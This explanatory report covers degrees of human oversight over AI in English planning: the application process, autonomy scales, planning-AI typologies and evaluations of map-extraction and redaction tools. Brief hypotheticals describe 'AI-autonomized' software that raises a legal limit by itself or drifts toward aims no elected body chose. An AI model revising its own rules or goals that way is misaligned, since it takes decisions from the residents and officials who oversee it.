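# Degrees of Human Oversight in AI-Supported Public Planning Decisions

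## How planning decisions are made and where people review them

Urban and land-use planning is the public control of what people build and how they use land. A planning authority, usually a council or a city, carries it out and employs professional planning officers, who assess proposals and decide most of them. Some authorities now use artificial intelligence (AI) to turn old paper maps into data, summarise an application, or draft a first assessment for an officer to consider. Human oversight is the control that people keep over what such software produces. It ranges from an officer making every decision and using AI only to look things up, to software issuing approvals and people stepping in when something goes wrong. How much a given degree of oversight matters depends on the decision, so it helps to know how authorities reach decisions without AI.

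### Plans and applications

Planning authorities make plans and decide applications. In plan-making, they prepare the policies, maps and site allocations that later decisions must follow or take into account. For example, a council might mark a field at the edge of town for 200 homes. It decides an application when, for instance, a family asks for permission to add a kitchen at the back of its house.

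In England the central document is the Local Plan. The authority prepares it with residents, developers and landowners, and an independent inspector examines it before the authority can adopt it. According to the *Plain English guide to the planning system* (2015), a government introduction, the inspector checks that the authority has met the legal requirements and that the plan is "sound", which includes being justified by the evidence. The current *National Planning Policy Framework* (NPPF), which the government published in August 2026, has separate policies for making plans and for deciding applications.

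Planning systems also differ in how much freedom they give decision-makers. In a discretionary system, an officer or committee judges each application on its merits against policy, while a rule-based system gives a right to approval to any proposal that meets fixed written standards. England's system is mostly discretionary, so two identical extensions can get different decisions if one would darken a neighbour's only kitchen window.

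England does have some rule-based planning, though, and many homeowners use it. Under permitted development rights, national legislation grants permission for certain kinds of building work, and a homeowner whose extension stays within the limits can build it without a planning application. Some of these rights don't require the homeowner to tell the council, so nobody can count those projects, and the official statistics, *Planning applications in England* (2026), leave them out. For other permitted development rights, the homeowner must first ask whether the council needs to approve particular details. Councils reported 5,200 of these requests between January and March 2026, just over half of them for larger house extensions, and refused about 1,000.

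Ministers would like more of the planning system to work by rule. Pennycook (2026), in *Creating a clear, rules-based planning system*, a letter he sent as housing minister, described the new national policies as "clear and rules-based". Dehon, Townsend and colleagues (2026), who are planning barristers, point out in *The revised NPPF* that the decision-maker still chooses how much weight to give a policy and may depart from it, even where ministers have worded it as an instruction. Several of the new tests also call for judgement, such as whether local infrastructure can cope with a scheme of a given size. The new policy treats about 800 metres as a reasonable walking distance to a station, and the barristers expect disputes over whether to measure it along the street or in a straight line. England's planning system therefore remains discretionary, with firmer direction from central government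 than before.

### A house extension, step by step

Suppose a family in England wants a two-storey rear extension that is too big for permitted development. The family submits a householder application, which is used for extending or altering a single home.

**Validation.** Council staff check that the application is complete, and much of this work is mechanical. For example, under Central Bedfordshire Council's *Planning application validation requirements*, the location plan must be at a scale of 1:1250 or 1:2500, mark north and outline the site in red. Blaby District Council aims to accept or reject the paperwork within 10 working days, according to its *How we validate a planning application*. Once an application is valid, the council registers it, names a case officer to handle it and opens the consultation.

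The council consults people about the proposal by sending letters to neighbours or posting a notice at the site, and anyone may comment, normally for 21 days. The officer must take account of comments that bear on planning, such as an objection about lost daylight. An objection that the extension will lower the value of the house next door generally does not count, because the courts have treated that as a purely private interest.

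The case officer visits the site because even accurate drawings can give a poor idea of a slope, a neighbour's window or the character of a street. South Cambridgeshire District Council's *Local validation checklist* places this visit straight after registration.

**Policy assessment.** The case officer compares the proposal with the development plan (the Local Plan and any neighbourhood plan) and with national policy. The government guidance *Determining a planning application* sets out the legal test, which is that the decision must follow the development plan unless "material considerations" indicate otherwise. A material consideration is anything relevant to the planning decision. The courts have the final say on whether something is material, but the decision-maker chooses how much weight to give it, and judges intervene only if that choice is unreasonable. The officer weighs the proposal's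 benefits against its harms, which planners call the planning balance.

**Officer's report.** The case officer writes up the relevant factors and recommends approval or refusal.

For small extensions, a senior officer reads the report and approves the recommendation if he or she agrees with it, according to Doncaster Council's *Planning decisions*. The officer has this power through delegation, the legal transfer of a decision from elected councillors to an officer or committee. Larger and more controversial schemes often go to a planning committee of councillors, which receives the officer's recommendation. Officers made 96% of all decisions in the first quarter of 2026, up from around 75% in 2000. Foot Anstey's *The National Scheme of Delegation* reports that England-wide delegation rules, due to start on 31 October 2026, should raise the share again.

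The council has eight weeks from validation to decide, unless the applicant agrees in writing to a longer period, as applicants often do. In the statistical category that includes householder applications, councils decided 56% of cases within eight weeks in early 2026, and 90% within eight weeks or an agreed extension.

The council sends the family a written decision notice. If the council refuses permission, the notice must give full and precise reasons and list the relevant plan policies. It need not give reasons for granting permission, although the supporting paperwork should show how the council reached that decision. Councils grant about nine in ten householder applications, so in most cases the officer's report is the main record of the reasoning. That makes it somewhat important whether a person or an AI system wrote the report.

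**Appeal.** The family can appeal if the council refuses permission, attaches conditions to it, or misses its deadline. An inspector from the Planning Inspectorate, a national agency, usually decides the appeal on behalf of the Secretary of State. A neighbour who thinks the council wrongly approved the extension cannot appeal and can only ask a court whether the decision was lawful.

### Facts, rules and values

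Some of these steps establish facts, some apply rules, and some weigh one good against another. No statute classifies them this way, and several steps involve more than one kind. The distinction is still useful because a reviewer can check a measurement against the site and the application of a rule against its text, but can check how goods were weighed only against another person's judgement.

| Step | Who acts | A typical question about the extension | Kind of work |
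|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Council staff | Is the site outlined in red at the right scale? | Rule |
| Consultation | Neighbours and others comment; the case officer reads | What would the extension do to the house next door? | Fact, plus a rule about which objections count |
| Site visit | Case officer | How close is the neighbour's window? | Fact |
| Policy assessment | Case officer | Which policies apply, and does the design meet them? | Rule, often with judgement |
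| Report | Case officer | Is a larger home worth next door's lost daylight? | Value |
| Decision | Senior officer or committee | Is the recommendation right? | Value |
| Reasons | Council | Which policies justify the refusal? | Rule |
| Appeal | Planning inspector | Should the family have permission? | All three |

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which runs planning policy in England, divides work similarly between planning officers and an AI prototype that it began testing with three councils in May 2026. In MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), the software does the "administrative" work of sorting incoming applications, finding relevant policies and precedents, and flagging site constraints. The officer still weighs competing considerations and judges the effects on people's homes.

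That line is hard to maintain in practice. An officer who never learns that the house stands in a conservation area (a district with legal protection for its historic character) will weigh the wrong things, however carefully. Choosing which past decisions count as precedents also takes judgement, and it happens before the officer starts weighing. Someone can sincerely review the final balance and still miss an error made earlier in the process.

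### Before, during and after

People can exercise oversight of a planning decision at three moments.

People first set the aims and rules, before any application arrives. Ministers write national policy, and councils adopt Local Plans. A council also decides which cases its officers may handle and can attach conditions or limits to that power, subject to any national rules. If software is used, this is also when to decide what it may do and which cases it must pass to a person.

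Oversight during the process means approving individual cases. The senior officer who reads the report on the family's extension does this, and so does a committee that votes on a housing estate.

Appeals, complaints, court challenges and audits come after the decision, as does enforcement against people who build without permission. Central government also uses appeal results to grade councils. An authority risks formal "designation" as a poor performer if inspectors overturn more than 10% of its decisions over the assessment period. Ten authorities had that status in June 2026 for the quality of their decisions on major applications. Developers in those areas may take major schemes directly to the Planning Inspectorate, but householder applications stay with the council whatever its record.

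However, appeals mainly expose wrongful refusals, because applicants have little reason to challenge an approval and neighbours cannot appeal. With 90% of householder applications approved, most wrongful approvals will come to light only if someone goes to court or an auditor reopens the file.

Two terms from the study of automation describe the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, so oversight happens during the process. In the press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, the government promises this for its prototype, with a qualified planning officer reviewing and approving every assessment before any decision. With a *human on the loop*, outputs take effect without individual approval, but a person monitors the system and can intervene. An authority might, for example, let software issue permits for garden sheds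 that meet fixed dimensions while an officer watches the results and can suspend the service. Most of the human effort then goes into writing the rules beforehand and checking results afterwards. The simplest permitted development rights involve even less oversight, since no official sees the project unless somebody reports it.

Both terms describe a person's place in the process but not how closely that person checks the decision. A senior officer who spends an afternoon on a report is in the loop, and so is one who clicks "approve" after ten seconds. Being on the loop has a further difficulty in planning because building can start once permission is granted, so an officer who spots an error a month later may find the foundations already laid.

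### The volume of cases

The choice between these arrangements is pressing because authorities handle so many small cases. In the year to March 2026, English district-level authorities received 315,900 applications and decided 298,100. Householder applications made up 151,900 of the decisions (51%), or roughly 600 every working day. The government's press release gives higher figures of around 350,000 applications a year, with householder cases at "nearly 70%". MHCLG uses a similar 70% for the share of officers' workload, rather than of applications, that householder and similar cases take up. The official statistics are the better guide to the count. Staffing is also a constraint. In the foreword to MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* (2026), the government's chief planner, Joanna Averley, reports that departments are larger on average, but that trouble recruiting is widespread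 and skills gaps still affect the service.

MHCLG hopes to cut the processing time for householder applications from eight weeks to four, and its long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions". It also promises that a human planning officer will always be involved. An officer has time to read the file before signing if processing takes four weeks, but near-instant processing would limit the officer to a brief check, or to setting rules beforehand and auditing decisions afterwards.

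## Scales that grade AI involvement in planning

An officer who approves every decision is in the loop, whether they started from a blank page or from a report that software had written. Researchers have built scales to measure this difference, some for planning and some for machines in general. Scales make systems easier to compare, although a single grade for a whole system can be misleading.

### Four types of planning AI

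Peng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Pathway of Urban Planning AI*, sorted planning AI into four types: AI-assisted, AI-augmented, AI-automated and AI-autonomized. They derived the types from a scoping review, which is a broad survey of the published literature. Such a review can show which uses of AI people have tried or proposed, but it doesn't usually test how well they work, so the typology gives no evidence that one type leads to better decisions than another.

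Peng and colleagues present the types as a progression, and their subtitle, *From Planning Support to Plan-Making*, shows its direction. A table published by Peng's research centre at the University of Florida shows each type as a loop between planner and AI. AI autonomy rises through the series to "planner-out-of-the-loop".

Their subject is planning as a whole. For the software on one officer's desk, it helps to define the labels more narrowly, by who assesses a proposal, who decides it and who sets the rules:

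- *AI-assisted*: AI supplies information, and people do the assessment and decide. For example, software reads an old paper map and flags that a house stands in a conservation area.
- *AI-augmented*: AI also supplies an assessment, a recommendation or a draft plan, and people review it and decide. The officer might open the file to find a draft report that recommends approval.
- *AI-automated*: software completes the task within rules that people have set, while people handle exceptions and audit the results. A permit service for garden sheds of fixed dimensions would work this way.
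- *AI-autonomized*: AI also sets or revises the aims and rules, with little or no human direction. Here the shed software might raise the height limit by itself after noticing that few neighbours complain.

Choi (2025), in *AI-in-the-Loop Planning for Transportation Electrification*, notes that the four types "often overlap", and Choi's own search for car-charging sites in Austin, Texas, is an example. Choi calls the site analysis AI-augmented, but the AI classified land and found car parks in aerial images, which is assistance under the definitions above. However, this information changed which sites came out as most suitable, so "assisted" understates the AI's part.

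The boundary between automated and autonomized can be just as hard to draw. Suppose a council trains a model on ten years of its own decisions and lets it approve small extensions. Nobody wrote down the standard that the model applies, and it may have learned patterns that councillors never voted for, such as approving applications from certain streets more readily. The council did choose the training data and can switch the model off, so "AI-automated" is probably the better label, although people set the rules only in a loose sense.

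A council need not move through the levels of a scale in order, and it can move back down. A very simple program can compare the height of a shed with a legal limit, so a council could automate shed permits years before it uses AI to summarise a letter. It might also automate a task, find too many errors in the audit and go back to having an officer decide each case.

### Older scales from engineering

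Engineers worked on this problem long before planners did. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how people control underwater vehicles remotely. Signals travel slowly through water, so a vehicle on the seabed has to do some things without waiting for its operator. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways to divide a task between person and computer. Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens later simplified the ten levels. The table follows their version, with an invented planning example for each level.

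| Level | What the computer does | In a planning office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer works from the paper file |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Software lists every decision open to the officer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It leaves two: approve, or approve with a condition about obscured glass |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends approval with the condition |
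| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | It sends the decision notice when the officer clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the notice at 5 p.m. on Friday unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | It sends the notice and copies in the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | It sends the notice, and the officer can look it up in a log |
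| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | It alerts the officer to cases that it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | It sends notices that no officer sees or can stop |

Up to level 5 a person is in the loop, because nothing takes effect without their approval. At level 6 silence counts as approval, so if an officer is off sick, the proposals in their queue can take effect without anyone reviewing them.

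Many automated services are designed to leave exceptions to people. Such a service works at level 9 if the software decides which cases are exceptional. The council keeps control of the referrals if it lists the exceptions beforehand, for instance by sending every case involving a house in a conservation area to an officer.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that the ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting. Machines also gather and interpret information, and a system can do much of that while leaving the choice to a person. Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore split a task into four functions and graded the automation of each separately, from low to high: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing and acting.

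**Acquiring information** means collecting and registering the facts. At a moderate level, software might highlight the objections about daylight but leave all the neighbours' letters in view. At a higher level, the software filters the letters, and the officer sees only those it selects.

**Analysing information** means working out what the facts imply. The software might estimate how much light a window will lose, or go further and combine several measurements into one daylight score. A single score is quicker to read, but the officer can less easily see how each measurement affected it.

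**Choosing** means selecting a course of action, such as approval or refusal. The ten levels fit this function best.

**Acting** means carrying out the choice, which in planning usually comes down to issuing the decision notice.

Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to consider the effects on the person first, then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. Heavy automation can reduce workload, but it can also leave people less aware of what is going on, too trusting of the machine and out of practice. The general advice was that high automation of acquiring and analysing information can be reasonable if the system is reliable, but people should make more of the decisions where mistakes would do serious harm.

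MHCLG's prototype divides the work in much the same way, so the condition about reliability applies to it too.

### Grading one house extension

Take the family that wants a two-storey rear extension, and suppose that their council uses software to process the application. The software reads the drawings and letters, drafts a report and recommends a decision. The officer visits the site, reviews the draft and decides. Graded function by function, the application looks like this:

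| Function | What the software does | What the officer does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Reads the drawings, looks up map constraints, selects points from the neighbours' letters | Visits the site | High |
| Analysing | Measures the extension, tests its effect on daylight, matches it to policies | Reads the results | High |
| Choosing | Recommends approval | Weighs the case and decides | Moderate (level 4) |
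| Acting | Sends the notice after the officer approves it | Approves the notice | Moderate (level 5) |

The usual label for this whole process would be "AI-augmented", since AI supplies a recommendation and a person decides. That label fits the "choosing" row well enough, but it doesn't show that software produced nearly all the facts in the report.

A small measurement error can change the result of the 45-degree test that many English councils use for daylight. The officer draws a line on the floor plan from the middle of the neighbour's nearest window, at 45 degrees to the wall and towards the extension. If the extension crosses the line, it may block too much light.

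Suppose two houses have level back walls, an extension sticks out 4 metres from one of them, and the middle of the neighbour's kitchen window is 3.5 metres along from the side of the extension. A 45-degree line from there goes out one metre for every metre it goes along, so it is 3.5 metres from the back wall when it reaches the extension, which crosses it by half a metre. If the software misread the drawing and placed the window a metre further away, the line would be 4.5 metres out at that point and the extension would pass with half a metre to spare.

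The draft report now contains the sentence "the proposal passes the 45-degree test". An officer could weigh the planning balance carefully, agree with the recommendation in good faith and still approve an extension that fails the council's own test. The site visit is the best chance to notice the mistake, if the officer checks the window rather than treating the daylight question as settled.

An officer at a neighbouring council might instead visit the site, measure the window, read every letter and type up the findings before the software suggests a decision. This system is also AI-augmented, because it makes a recommendation. But the officer has seen and measured the window, so the recommendation is much easier to challenge.

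A third council might ban recommendations and use AI only to read drawings, run tests and summarise letters. Its officer would still receive the same wrong daylight result as the officer at the first council. Although its system counts as AI-assisted, which sounds more cautious, this council is more exposed to this particular error than the neighbour whose software recommends decisions.

Grading by function also has limits, because the four grades can't separate functions that software performs in a single step. A language model that summarizes six letters in a paragraph is acquiring information, but it also selects the important objections, which is a form of analysis and perhaps the beginning of a choice. The grades still draw attention to the letters, when an officer might otherwise look only at the recommendation.

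The risk also changes from one function to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that organisations which deploy AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. For the extension, issuing the notice is the obvious step to guard, because the family can then start building. A mistake in the summary is easy to correct before the council approves the extension, but afterwards it is about as hard to undo as the approval itself.

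### What the officer still does, and where

Scales for AI agents focus more on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels, from least to most agent autonomy, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

On this scale the approver is one step from the observer. An officer who approves every decision has a veto, but if approving is their only job, they may have had little to do with the earlier work. The officer's control depends partly on whether they also visit the site, read the letters and can ask for a different analysis.

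The vocabulary isn't consistent between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes levels at which the AI rises from tool to consultant, collaborator and expert. Its "consultant" is an AI that gives advice when asked, whereas in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* the consultant is the human. A council buying a "consultant-level" system should probably ask the supplier whether the consultant is the AI or the human.

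The planning typology also doesn't specify where a level applies. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reviews how other industries grade autonomy and finds that the levels for self-driving cars depend on the environment in which the car can operate, who is responsible for the driving and who takes over when the system can't cope. For example, a car that can be trusted to drive itself on dry motorways can't necessarily be trusted to do so on an icy lane.

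The label "AI-automated approval" might refer to sheds under a certain height on ordinary suburban plots, or to every house extension in a city, including those beside listed buildings. The chance of a serious mistake is very different in these two cases. An authority that describes its software as automated would tell residents much more if it also named the types of application covered and the officer who handles the other applications.

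The level of AI involvement can also rise without anyone changing the software. The Academy of Social Sciences' *AI in urban planning* (2024), a briefing by Ulrich Graute, describes three possible positions for AI: a means of control over city life, a technical tool, and a "digital twin" that gives planners alternative options. Graute warns that as planners get used to its recommendations, AI may gradually gain influence and become a co-pilot. An officer who used to read all six letters and now reads only the summary has handed over part of the job, but the council's records would still describe the system as AI-assisted.

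### Sorting by task

Several recent schemes for planning AI grade individual tasks rather than the whole system. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) compares language models with professional judgement on a set of test questions called UPBench. Its results are the basis for "differential delegation", a principle under which planners hand some kinds of work to AI and do others themselves.

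The paper finds that AI does some tasks well enough that reviewing its output takes a planner less work than producing the analysis from scratch. For other tasks, AI can write a first draft, which the planner must revise heavily and check against local rules. The paper advises against delegating regulatory interpretation, value judgements and implementation strategy to AI because it considers the professional risk unacceptable.

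If an officer needs two hours to write an assessment and 20 minutes to check an AI draft, the 100 minutes saved are a real gain only if the officer catches about as many errors while checking as careful drafting would have avoided. The harm to a neighbour from one wrongly approved extension can far outweigh the time saved.

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* also suggests that the tasks it would keep from AI will stay difficult, because of features such as planning's ties to local institutions, its competing values and its democratic accountability. A better model might learn how a particular council reads its own policies, and test scores from 2026 can't rule that out. But democratic accountability is a reason for elected people to keep a decision even if a model answers every question correctly.

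*Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* (Yang, Li and Biljecki, 2025) proposes a framework for AI agents with six components: analysis, generation, verification, evaluation, collaboration and decision. It is a position paper that sets out a design for future systems and does not rank them by level, but its components offer a finer way to grade AI involvement, step by step. Verification covers whether a proposal complies with the rules, such as whether the extension passes the 45-degree test. Evaluation covers the trade-offs, such as whether a bigger home justifies a darker kitchen next door. Generation matters less for the extension because the family's architect has already drawn the scheme, but it would be central if a council asked software to suggest sites for 200 homes.

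Yang and colleagues want agents to verify regulatory compliance, whereas *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* lists regulatory interpretation among the tasks to keep from AI. Much of this apparent disagreement may come from the kinds of rule each paper covers. Checking whether a shed is under 2.5 metres high takes a measurement. Applying England's 800-metre walk to a station requires someone to decide first whether to measure along streets or in a straight line. Software could do the measuring in both cases, but someone with authority should make that decision.

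Yang and colleagues also say that their agents would support human judgement rather than replace it, although "decision" is one of the framework's components. A planning authority would need to know whether that component recommends an outcome or implements one, since these are different levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

In *From Vision to Reality*, Othengrafen, Sievers and Reinecke (2025) reviewed 32 articles and held eight interviews with city officials and other experts. They sort AI into five types by what it does (analytical, functional, textual, visual and interactive) and into five phases by when planners use it, from early exploration of a site to monitoring after construction. In their scheme, making a land-use plan belongs to the formal planning phase, while building permission comes later, under design and implementation.

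The most useful distinction for oversight is between analytical AI, which finds patterns and informs a decision, and functional AI, which carries out actions. Software that estimates the solar potential of roofs is analytical, while a system that changes traffic lights as queues build up is functional. Othengrafen and colleagues conclude that AI "only suggests alternatives and possible solutions" and that planners must decide. This fits analytical AI well but functional AI less easily, because a planner can't consider each change of a traffic light before it happens. Planners have to decide earlier, when setting the limits within which the lights may change.

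### AI as a co-creative partner

Peng has since moved away from a ladder that ends with the planner out of the loop. In a lecture at New York University, *AI-Human Co-Creation in Urban Planning* (2025), he described AI as a "creative partner" and contrasted this with "sequential automation models". He and several of his current and former doctoral students develop the idea in *Symbiotic Planning Theory* (2026), and his book on it, *Symbiotic Planning for Urban Futures*, is due out in November 2026.

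Older theories describe planning as rational analysis, public participation or shared design. According to the paper, none of them gives guidance on when AI should propose, when people must authorize, or how to keep the process accountable. The paper argues that treating AI as a passive tool ignores its ability to produce options faster than planners can and to change how they see a problem, but that giving it autonomy would hand over judgements that belong to people. Its rule is "AI proposes, humans authorize."

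The framework has four parts: collaboration, options, refinement and execution, or CORE. The University of Florida's account of the paper describes the mechanism as "governed friction", meaning that a conflict between efficiency and public values should come into the open early enough for people to argue about it. It works in a cycle of three steps:

1. AI produces a draft that aims only at efficiency. The draft is a provocation, and its purpose is to expose any bias or unfairness that efficiency would bring.
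2. Planners and residents discuss what is wrong with the draft and turn their objections into binding constraints on the model.
3. The authority allows the model to continue only if its results meet standards of fairness and accountability. If they fall below a set threshold, reauthorization stops.

Suppose a council is choosing sites for new homes. A model that minimises building costs might put all of them on cheap land beside a busy road. Residents object to the noise and the long walk to school, so the council requires every site to have a primary school within a reasonable distance and sets a maximum noise level. It then runs the model again under those limits. A year later the council checks whether children in the new homes can get school places nearby, and it stops using the model if they can't.

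This changes the planner's job more than the word "partner" suggests. In an AI-augmented system, the planner mainly reviews a draft and decides. Under CORE, the planner also sets goals beforehand, brings residents into the argument, turns their objections into instructions a model can follow, compares models, and later checks the outcomes. Some of this is traditional planning work, but writing constraints for a model is a newer skill, and a poorly worded constraint could lose what residents meant. For example, "near a school" might produce homes next to a school that has no free places.

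The formal division of authority changes much less. An AI-augmented system sits roughly at the level of the engineering scale where the AI offers options or recommends one and a person approves the result. "Partner" may be an unfortunate word for the AI, because a human partner shares the blame when a project goes wrong. Peng's group gives the AI no such position and leaves goals, value judgements and final authority with people.

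The friction can be useful because an open conflict is easier to debate than one hidden in a model's settings, and checking outcomes can catch a scheme that satisfies every rule on paper but fails the people it was meant for. However, an efficient first draft could set the terms of the discussion. If residents spend three meetings improving the computer's map, they may never ask whether the council should have started with a different one. Comparing several models and recording why the planners chose one, as the framework recommends, may help if the models don't all start from the same aim.

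There is still little evidence for the theory, which the group has tried on only one programme, for shared e-scooters in Gainesville, Florida. The group acknowledges that its community sample was not random and that limited data from the scooter companies make it hard to establish causation. It has not tested its ideas for housing and climate adaptation, and it expects smaller agencies to need outside help to implement the framework.

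The cycle also seems to suit plan-making better than householder applications. A council has years to prepare a Local Plan and must consult on it anyway, but it has eight weeks to decide an application for a kitchen extension, and holding workshops for each one would be disproportionate. The council could still use the cycle when it writes the rules for its householder software, and again when it reviews a year of results.

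In *Computational Urban Science*, Yue and colleagues (2025) also describe AI as a partner and want communities to help shape the tools. Fu's *Towards AI Urban Planner in the Age of GenAI* (2025) lists human-machine co-design among the directions for future research, although its title seems to suggest that AI will replace the planner.

### Tasks and failures at each level

The labels remain a useful shorthand, as long as the authority also names the step and the kind of application. They describe who does the work, not who is legally responsible.

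The types of failure differ from one level to the next. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk at the "tool" level, so even modest assistance needs checking. An officer's mistake on a single file usually affects one site, whereas automated software repeats a faulty rule until someone finds the fault. If every English council used software with a rule that went wrong in one case in a hundred, about six of the roughly 600 householder decisions made each working day would be wrong.

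The table lists the most likely weakness for each level. Apart from over-reliance, these weaknesses are inferred from how the work is divided, not from measured failure rates. The partner model has its own row because it adds tasks before and after the decision.

| Level | Planner's task | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Check important facts against the file and the site; assess the proposal; decide | The software misses a conservation area or leaves out an objection, and the officer relies on its summary |
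| AI-augmented | Test the draft against the evidence; form an independent view of the planning balance; decide | The officer accepts a persuasive recommendation that rests on a wrong measurement |
| AI-automated | Set the rules and their limits; decide the excluded cases; audit a sample of the rest | A rule handles an unusual site badly, and the software repeats the error until an audit finds it |
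| AI-autonomized | Set outer limits, where possible; watch the results; keep the power to stop the system | The software shifts towards aims that no elected body chose, and nobody notices in time |
| Co-creative partner | Set goals; debate options with residents; write binding constraints; renew or withdraw the model's permission | The first draft frames the whole debate, or the constraints fail to capture what residents meant |

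## AI that extracts, redacts and summarises for planners

English councils use AI-assisted tools to turn old maps into data, to find personal details in documents before publishing them, and to summarise what residents write about a draft plan. An officer is supposed to check the output each time, but the work this takes varies greatly. Officers can usually check what is on the screen easily, but noticing what the software has left out is much harder.

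### Turning old maps into data

Extract is a tool that MHCLG built with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team inside government, and opened to every English planning authority in June 2026. It handles three kinds of document that restrict what people can do with their property: records of conservation areas, Tree Preservation Orders, and Article 4 Directions, which withdraw some permitted development rights in a particular area. In *Extract evaluation*, i.AI estimates that England has between 190,000 and 240,000 of these documents and the national Planning Data platform holds only 20–25% of them.

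An officer uploads a scan, and Extract processes the text and the map separately. A language model reads the text and fills in a fixed set of fields, such as the title, the dates and the species of each tree. The developers found the map harder to process. MHCLG's *Extract* (2025) describes how the software traces the boundary on the old map and looks for features that also appear on a modern one, such as road junctions and the corners of buildings. It then stretches and rotates the old map until the two line up, which gives the boundary its real-world coordinates. The officer compares the draft with the original, corrects each part in turn and exports the record.

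In MHCLG's early experiment, which lasted about 12 weeks, 90% of the traced boundaries matched the shape a person had drawn, and 82% had their centres close to the right place. These were separate tests on a small set of documents, and a useful record has to pass both. For the later evaluation, i.AI used 413 existing records and set a standard for a "good" draft map of each type.

| Document | What counts as a good draft map | Estimated share of drafts that are good |
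|---|---|---|
| Conservation area | At least 80% overlap with the area a person drew | 81–89% |
| Article 4 Direction | At least 80% overlap with the area a person drew | 40–58% |
| Tree Preservation Order | At least 80% of trees and zones roughly in the right place | 58–72% |

i.AI concluded that Extract "is not suitable to be an automated solution" and that officers must review and correct its drafts. Old maps and rural maps cause many of the failures, because they offer fewer landmarks to match. Extract couldn't place one tree order from Stoke-on-Trent, whose map had no road names or addresses on it. The output can also change from one run to the next. When i.AI ran the whole test set three times, 64% of documents produced a good draft every time and another 14% did so only sometimes. Running a document again may therefore help, but the officer still has to recognise which draft is the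 good one.

Even a good draft can contain a mistake that matters to somebody. i.AI measures overlap by dividing the area that both shapes cover by the area that either of them covers. Suppose a conservation area is a square 500 metres across, and Extract draws it at the right shape and size but 50 metres too far east. The two squares share a strip 450 metres wide and together span 550 metres, so the overlap is 450/550, or 82%, and the draft passes. But the draft leaves out everything within 50 metres of the conservation area's western edge, which could include a whole row of houses. i.AI acknowledges this and says its threshold identifies drafts that need only minor edits.

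Extract was more accurate than the existing manual records on some fields. It correctly captured the date a tree order was made in 93% of the test records, compared with 66% for the manual records, mostly because people had left that field empty. i.AI expects 90–97% of drafts to list every tree and zone in the order, and an officer can find any omissions fairly quickly by checking the list against the original.

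Extract saves time, but less than the headline figures suggest. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) contrasts up to two hours of manual work with two minutes for Extract, which compares the slowest manual jobs with an average unchecked draft. *Extract evaluation* reports that manual work takes 15 minutes to two hours, and checking a good draft takes 5 to 20 minutes. i.AI estimates that a council with about 600 documents would need 260 hours instead of 515, but has low confidence in this estimate because it is based on a small number of users in test conditions. Councils had also already digitised the documents used in the test, and if they did the easy ones first, the remaining ones will take longer.

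The officer's check is more important because few people who later use the record will have any reason to open the original map. MHCLG's *Extract* (2026) explains that officers confirm each record's accuracy before use, and that people can then rely on the verified data when making decisions. Councils can load the record into their own systems and publish it on the national platform, where applicants, software companies and other officers will find it.

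Suppose an officer in a hurry approves the data extracted from an Article 4 Direction, and a row of houses is missing. A homeowner in that row looks up the address, finds no restriction and builds an extension without applying. The direction still applies in law, so the council may have to take enforcement action against someone who relied on its own data. No officer would have made a planning decision about the extension, so a rule that a human makes every decision wouldn't have helped.

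### Redacting and checking documents

Councils must put planning applications on a public register, but data protection law requires them to protect the personal information inside. So someone has to go through the documents and remove details such as phone numbers and signatures. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes an AI system that helps with this work. Four UK authorities, ranging from a largely rural area to a London borough, began piloting it in autumn 2025. Barber works for Arcus Global, whose planning software contains the tool, so the paper is also a supplier's account.

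The system lists every possible personal detail it finds, with a confidence score, and the officer confirms each item before the software removes it from the file. It suggests a title, date and scale for each document, which the officer corrects and saves. It also marks features on drawings, such as a north arrow or scale bar. For a site location plan, a simple fixed rule then tests whether the drawing has a north arrow and an acceptable scale, and the officer confirms or overrides the result.

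Malmqvist and Barber call this design "AI-in-the-loop". The officer does the job with AI as an assistant, and the system commits nothing without explicit approval. They contrast it with "human-in-the-loop", meaning AI that acts alone and passes difficult cases to a person. In the more usual sense of that term, the pilot also has a human in the loop, so a council comparing products would do better to ask suppliers what the system does without human input than to rely on the label.

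The accuracy figures come from an earlier proof of concept, which the developers tested on 440 documents from two authorities. They treated planners' existing work as correct, generally with only one planner's judgement for each label. The most important measure is recall, the share of the personal details in the documents that the system found.

| Personal detail | Recall |
|---|---|
| Email addresses | 99% |
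| Phone numbers | 98% |
| Names | 97% |
| Postal addresses | 94% |
| Signatures | 92% |

These results are good compared with an older method based on word patterns and dictionaries, which found only 90% of names in a comparable test. But the new system still missed 8 in every 100 signatures, and the approval step does little to catch them. The officer checks a list of what the system found, which exposes false alarms, such as a street name mistaken for a surname, but not missed signatures. To find those, the officer has to look through the whole document, which is the work the tool should save.

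The median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35 in the same tests. An officer can confirm a short list in 35 seconds but can't read a long report in that time to find a name the list omits. Users also accepted 92% of the system's suggestions, but this doesn't mean that 92% were correct, because people sometimes accept a machine's output without checking it properly (automation bias).

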